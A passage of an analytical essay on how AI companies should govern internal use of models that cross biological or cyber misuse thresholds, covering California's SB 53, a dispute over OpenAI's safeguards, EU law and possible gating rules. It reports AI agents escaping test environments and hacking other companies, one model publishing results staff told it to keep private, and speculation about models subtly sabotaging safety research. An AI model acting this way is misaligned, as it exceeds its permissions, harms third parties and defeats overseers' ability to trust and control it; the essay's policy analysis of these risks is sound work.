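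Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, considers the law's lack of detailed requirements arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason not to write a list of required controls into a statute, but it does less to justify letting the same company write the standard, interpret it and judge its own compliance, as the first public dispute under SB 53 showed.

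### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of such a model. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

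OpenAI did not claim to have met the requirement. It had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months, but the monitors checked activity after it had happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests had not shown such autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

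The framework uses those words to describe the risk, not to list required safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's best evidence of ambiguity is the word "probably" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, but that also means an outsider had publicly noticed the problem ten months before OpenAI said it had.

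Even on OpenAI's reading, the company treated the two capabilities inconsistently. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. But it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy while admitting that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. If it had applied the same caution to both, the safeguards would have been required.

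The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, also found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. This makes it harder to defend a confident finding that the model lacks long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, though it doesn't prove that the model has it.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. It is less certain that OpenAI broke the law, because a court might accept that the company had interpreted an unclear document in good faith. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation, and there appears to have been no penalty over this model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

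OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in a future version of the Preparedness Framework, but it has not yet published that version. After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act will probably affect internal research much as California's law does, because it too leaves the contents of the framework largely to the developer. Both laws could be short-lived, because in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. It did not propose a federal requirement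 for safety frameworks.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But they don't have to give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on a model until they place it on the EU market, so a company that never releases a model may never have to submit one.

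The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests. However, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test that ends with an agent inside another company's database, even if nobody intended that. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

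Everyday staff work is not obviously research or testing, so it has to be considered separately. The act's preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes does not count as being on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's public products might fall under that exception, but a model that only helps researchers design its successor probably would not, at least until the successor goes on sale.

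## Should a misuse threshold restrict internal research at all?

Crossing a biological threshold is a weak reason to stop internal research, but a good reason to log employees' use of the model and limit who can use a copy without refusals. Crossing a cyber threshold is a stronger reason to stop research, because a model that is good at hacking can do damage without a malicious person directing it. Even then, the priority is to stop work in environments the model might escape, including any safety research done there.

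### Why let the research continue?

Misuse thresholds are based on how much a model would help a malicious person. At OpenAI's High level in biology, the danger comes from the large number of novices who might use the model. A company can keep novices away from the model by not releasing it and by guarding the weights, and neither step requires the company's researchers to stop work.

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a series of short posts, that the models of the time would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year if they were "fully unmitigated". This informal guess presumably applies to models that anyone can use freely. Greenblatt still thought it no big deal for Anthropic's security to be temporarily weaker than it should have been for Opus 4. If temporarily weak security against theft is tolerable,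 use by vetted employees probably is too.

Stein-Perlman argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that biological and cyber misuse are relatively low-stakes for models that users access through a company's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first and the company could then withdraw the model. An internal model is even easier to withdraw. The argument is stronger for cyber misuse than for biological misuse, where the first successful attack might be large.

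Stopping research would also hinder safety work. The people who build filters need the model's unfiltered answers, and some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only in the most capable models. A company that locked such a model away would still own it but would understand it less well. Amodei has called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He was arguing for more time before stronger models arrive, so his point supports studying existing models but not training their successors.

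### Carlsmith's "sweet spot"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) gives the most developed argument for using dangerous models in safety research. It describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up capabilities research. In the other, people use AI safely to improve alignment research, risk assessment and society's ability to slow down, which lets them use the next generation of AI safely too. If only capabilities research benefits from AI labour, it will probably advance faster than safety research.

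Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the period when AI is capable enough to radically improve safety work but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. He suggests that if companies can slow down for only a limited time, they might do it during this period. An earlier pause would give safety researchers less capable AI to work with, and a later one would have them working with AI that could take over. But he isn't sure the time is limited. Practice at slowing down might make later pauses easier, and a company that races to the last moment gives people good reason to doubt it will stop.

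Crossing a biological threshold does not end the sweet spot, which lasts until the model itself could overpower the people trying to control it. The threshold depends on what a person could do with the model's help. Biological knowledge does not help a model leave its sandbox, but it could help one that had already escaped. Carlsmith includes biological weapons among the attacks that society should prepare for, through faster diagnostics and better disease surveillance.

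A cyber threshold is closer to the end of the sweet spot because many of the precautions are software, which the model might be able to hack. A model at OpenAI's Critical level may still be far from able to disempower humanity, but crossing that threshold is a good reason to test the precautions again. The company can also prolong the sweet spot by using the model's hacking ability to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. Carlsmith notes that AI labour can strengthen the precautions in this way.

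A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that safety depends on much more than a model's capability, including how well the company coordinates its own people. This is a good objection for internal use, because two companies could have equally capable models and only one might be able to contain its model. No capability threshold could then mark the end of the sweet spot for both.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that a power-seeking model would sabotage safety research while doing other work properly. Transformer describes how it might do so subtly, by altering some numbers, hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers towards false leads. Researchers might not know that the resulting finding was untrustworthy. A model's score on a biology test doesn't measure whether it would do this, so the case for safety research with the strongest models depends on separate evidence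 about how those models behave.

### The risk from staff, in invented numbers

Suppose one person in 100,000 would try to misuse a model with dangerous biological capabilities in a given year. Suppose also that the company has 2,000 staff and that a public release would reach 100 million users. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real rates.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Calculation | Expected attempts a year with the model's help |
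|---|---|---|
| Only staff use the model, without filters | 2,000 ÷ 100,000 | 0.02 |
| Public release without filters | 100 million ÷ 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Public release with filters that stop 99.9% of attempts | 1,000 × 0.001 | 1 |
| A 1% yearly chance that the weights leak to a million people | 0.01 × (1 million ÷ 100,000) | 0.1 |

Staff use alone would lead to one attempt every 50 years on average, and an unfiltered public release would lead to 50,000 times as many. Dividing Greenblatt's guess by 50,000 gives about one expected death a year from staff use. This estimate is crude because it assumes an employee is no more dangerous than anyone else.

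Good filters make the difference much smaller. If they stop 99.9% of users' attempts, the public still makes 50 times as many unblocked attempts as the staff do. An employee with a model that never refuses and expert colleagues to consult might be 50 times as likely as a typical user to succeed, which would make the two risks about equal. If the filters stopped 99.999% of attempts, the number of unblocked attempts by the public would fall to 0.01, below the number for staff. Better protection of the released model therefore increases the share of the remaining risk that comes from the company's own employees.

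The leak in the last row adds five times as many expected attempts as direct misuse by staff, so protecting the weights would do more good than restricting what researchers may ask the model.

The rate of attempted misuse by staff is the least reliable number. Vetting should make it lower than the rate for the public, but a foreign intelligence service can choose which employees to bribe or threaten. A clean record can't rule out a much higher rate, and one in 1,000 would mean two attempts a year, which is too many to justify leaving employees unmonitored.

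### Malicious insiders, missing refusals and theft

Monitoring is the obvious safeguard against a malicious or coerced employee. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that companies log how people use their models and review those patterns against each person's role. This would help with most employees, since someone in sales has no reason to ask about growing pathogens. It would help much less with the few people who test biological capabilities, because their job is to ask such questions. For that group, a company could require a second person's approval before anyone uses a copy of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, though this would slow their work somewhat.

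Hacking is harder to monitor. Forethought points out that people have to find a software flaw before they can patch it, so defensive work can look much like the start of an attack. A reviewer might have to follow what happened to the flaw afterwards.

A company could also choose never to make models without refusals, an option Forethought lists. That would remove the most dangerous copies but make the threshold tests less reliable. It would also be hard to enforce, because technical staff often fine-tune models in their research, and any fine-tuning could weaken the refusals. Letting a small group use models without refusals through a system that records every request seems better than a ban that researchers could break by accident.

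Wider access also gives thieves more people and accounts to target. An unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. The group may not have come through an employee, since Anthropic was also giving the model to outside organisations. Still, the episode shows how quickly people will try to access a model that its developer has called too dangerous to release.

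Stopping research would do little by itself to prevent theft, because the weights would still be on the company's servers. To remove the danger, the company would have to delete them or put them somewhere almost nobody could reach. Restricting direct access to the weights would leave most of the research unaffected. Further training, however, can produce a second set of weights whose theft would be more dangerous than theft of the first.

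### Capabilities research under another name

Carlsmith worries that the idea of using AI for safety will provide "cover" for dangerous capabilities work, and that real safety work may accidentally speed up capabilities. Some projects, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, advance both safety and capabilities.

This objection matters most if a rule exempts only safety research. If all internal research may continue, nobody has a reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research. The objection still matters in that case, though, because companies also cite safety research to justify building and keeping the strongest models, and this argument is weaker if they do little of it. A company that used a new model for capabilities research 95% of the time could not justify most of its use this way. Companies could answer the objection by publishing how much computing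 power each kind of research receives.

### Power in a few hands

Forethought's main concern is that a small group could use very advanced AI to seize control of a country. One of its arguments applies directly to rules that restrict release but not internal use. It expects that as models become more dangerous, companies will withhold the models' strongest abilities from the public and may eventually restrict most employees too. Executives could demand an exemption without monitoring, perhaps to save time or reduce legal liability. A restriction meant to prevent misuse would then leave the most dangerous abilities with the people who already have the most power.

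Staff already use models months before the public does, and once AI speeds up AI research, a few months could mean a very large difference in capability. If a company holds back a release because of a misuse threshold but keeps using the model to build the next one, its advantage grows for as long as the hold lasts.

Stopping internal research would remove that advantage only if the stop also applied to executives. Forethought instead recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups, such as auditors and more than one branch of government, while several parties monitor their use. It would give hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems. It also recommends security that even a company's most senior people cannot bypass, and giving employees and auditors access to AI research capabilities, so that executives cannot secretly build models loyal to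 themselves.

This advice conflicts somewhat with the usual remedy for theft, which is to give fewer people access, but an auditor can use a model through a monitored system without holding the weights. Sharing access still carries a risk. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models as good at hacking as Mythos reduce the number of people needed to cause targeted political disruption. Its author expects similar abilities to reach other developers and eventually open models. If so, restricting one company's researchers would only help for a while, and each additional group with access might contain the few people such an attack would need.

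None of this is a good reason to stop research at today's biological thresholds. Forethought is mainly concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. A model that helps a novice make a known pathogen gives an executive very little political power. Hacking ability is more useful for taking control of institutions, so the argument is stronger at a cyber threshold. It is strongest when AI can automate AI research, and the companies have separate thresholds for that.

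### Why hacking is different

The invented numbers for biology depended on how many people could use the model. In cyber, the model itself may act, so the number of times it runs matters more. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day, and one run in 100 million leads to a harmful act that nobody asked for:

1,000,000 runs a day × 365 days ÷ 100,000,000 = 3.65 harmful acts a year

In this calculation, 20 researchers create the same risk as 2,000 if each group runs a total of a million agents a day, and vetting the researchers makes no difference. A company could perhaps tolerate 0.02 attempts at biological misuse a year without much further protection, but it would have to do something about 3.65 unprompted cyberattacks a year.

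KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. If each organisation corresponds to one run, that is about one run in 47,000, roughly 2,000 times the invented rate. At that frequency, a million runs a day would produce about 21 break-ins a day.

That rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary internal work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because of a misconfigured test environment. The rate could also be too low, because it may include many runs in which the model had no way to reach the internet. The comparison mainly shows how much the result depends on the environment, which the company controls.

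Other developers have had similar accidents. KTVU lists a test in which Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, in one case by guessing passwords. It also lists a test in which Meta's Muse reached the internet through a misconfiguration and hacked a company. Better isolation would prevent some of these incidents but not all. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blamed its own incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models, which would do harm to complete a narrow task.

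All of these incidents happened during testing, and most companies would want to exempt testing from any limit on research. In biology an exemption makes sense, because the tester is trustworthy and the model cannot do much alone. In cyber, a well-intentioned tester can set off an attack by accident. A rule for cyber should therefore depend on whether the environment can contain the model, and should apply to safety researchers as well.

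METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing models before public release does not adequately manage their risks. Such tests are standard for products like cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested to Transformer that an escaping model is more like a new aeroplane that crashes during a test flight and hits bystanders. METR's criticism is much stronger for cyber than for biology, where most of the danger begins when outsiders get the model.

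No public account of these break-ins describes harm anywhere near what the frameworks define as severe. In September 2026, however, Amodei warned, according to The Indian Express, that within six to 12 months misaligned agents might be able to create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, an unprompted cyberattack could cause harm that OpenAI counts as severe.

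The difference between biology and cyber could shrink. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology already covers a model that can create a biological threat without human help. A company that connected such a model to an automated laboratory would have to count the model's runs, as well as its staff, as possible sources of harm, as it would in cyber.

A company can also respond to what a model does, without waiting for it to cross a threshold. OpenAI withdrew one internal model after, among other incidents, it hacked its way onto the internet and published test results that staff had told it to keep private. Transformer reported that, according to an OpenAI safety researcher, the company had since improved its safeguards and put the model back into use. The withdrawal slowed the company somewhat but directly addressed the behaviour that had caused the trouble.

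### Three possible rules

A company that wants a clear policy on internal use could choose among three broad designs. All three delay public release until the filters are ready.

| Activity past the threshold | One gate for all use | Separate gates for internal use and release | Gates by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Waits for every safeguard | Starts once internal safeguards are ready | Starts first |
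| Safety research | Waits for every safeguard | Starts once internal safeguards are ready | Starts first |
| Capabilities research | Waits for every safeguard | Starts once internal safeguards are ready | Starts later |
| Everyday staff work | Waits for every safeguard | Starts once internal safeguards are ready | Starts later |

**One gate for all use** is the simplest rule and probably the easiest to check, because any use of the model before the gate opens is a violation. It also stops a company from keeping a dangerous capability to itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei has proposed similar legislation, which would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally, and would let the government block models it considered unsafe. His proposal would require an assessment at that stage, but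 not necessarily finished customer filters.

If the gate required finished filters, researchers would have to build them without using the model the filters were meant for. The company would also lose the model's help with its other work. Tech Trenches reports that METR found Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, with about 80% of the increase probably due to the company's own use of AI. If these effects add up, working without any AI would reduce the speed from 2 times the original to about 1.2 times, a loss of 40%. A gate on only the newest model would slow work less, because staff could still use older ones.

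A company can most easily evade a single gate by avoiding the finding that its model has crossed the threshold. It could test late, choose tests less likely to reveal the capability, or describe months of practical use as part of an evaluation. The temptation grows as the gate becomes more burdensome, which was Karnofsky's complaint about Anthropic's old policy.

Separate gates for internal use and customer release match the safeguards to the people and systems they protect against. For biology, the internal gate might require secure weights, logs and a short list of people who may use copies of the model that don't refuse requests. For cyber, it would also require isolation and monitoring that work against the model itself. Testing and safety research could begin once these safeguards were ready, even if customer filters were not. The added burden is modest for biology and larger for cyber,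 where monitoring takes a good deal of extra computing power.

A company could evade this rule by stretching "internal" to cover contractors, business partners or subsidiaries. Such groups can be large; Anthropic's feedback platforms include tens of thousands of people. To prevent this, the rule could count everyone with access, whoever employs them. A harder problem is that a company could keep a model internal indefinitely and gain the private advantage that worries Forethought. A deadline for telling the government and outside auditors about the model would help, though it would not give anyone else the model's abilities.

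**Gates by purpose** let testers and safety researchers use a new model before it is used for other work. The clearest existing example is Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model can be used for capabilities research. OpenAI did something milder in August when it gave safety workloads priority. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

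The total delay depends on how often new models arrive. If a company finished four frontier models a year (another invented number), 14-day waits would leave capabilities researchers without the newest model for 56 days, or about 15% of the year. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would add up to between 240 and 360 days. With 90-day waits, these researchers would almost always be working with the previous model.

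Slowing capabilities work may also help safety. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that delaying its next pretraining run helped it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A two-week wait would free far fewer people, and only if the company reassigned them.

Gates by purpose are the easiest of the three designs to evade. A manager can relabel a project, and a safety team's code and data can go into the next model as soon as the team finishes with them. If the wait begins only when training ends, researchers could also use a copy saved shortly before then. Tech Trenches complains that nobody appears to check Anthropic's 14-day wait or publish a log of which jobs used the new model. It compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore unless software enforces them. A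 company could enforce its rule in software by giving approved projects their own credentials and blocking all other projects.

Outside evaluators would still have to decide whether the approved projects were really safety research. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have let in, but says they have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The code and data that would show a project's purpose are probably among the things a company most wants to protect.

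Separate gates for internal use and external release seem the best response to a misuse threshold, with a much stricter internal gate for cyber than for biology. Gates based on the purpose of internal use address a different danger, that a new model will immediately speed up work on the next one, so a threshold for automated research is a better trigger for them.
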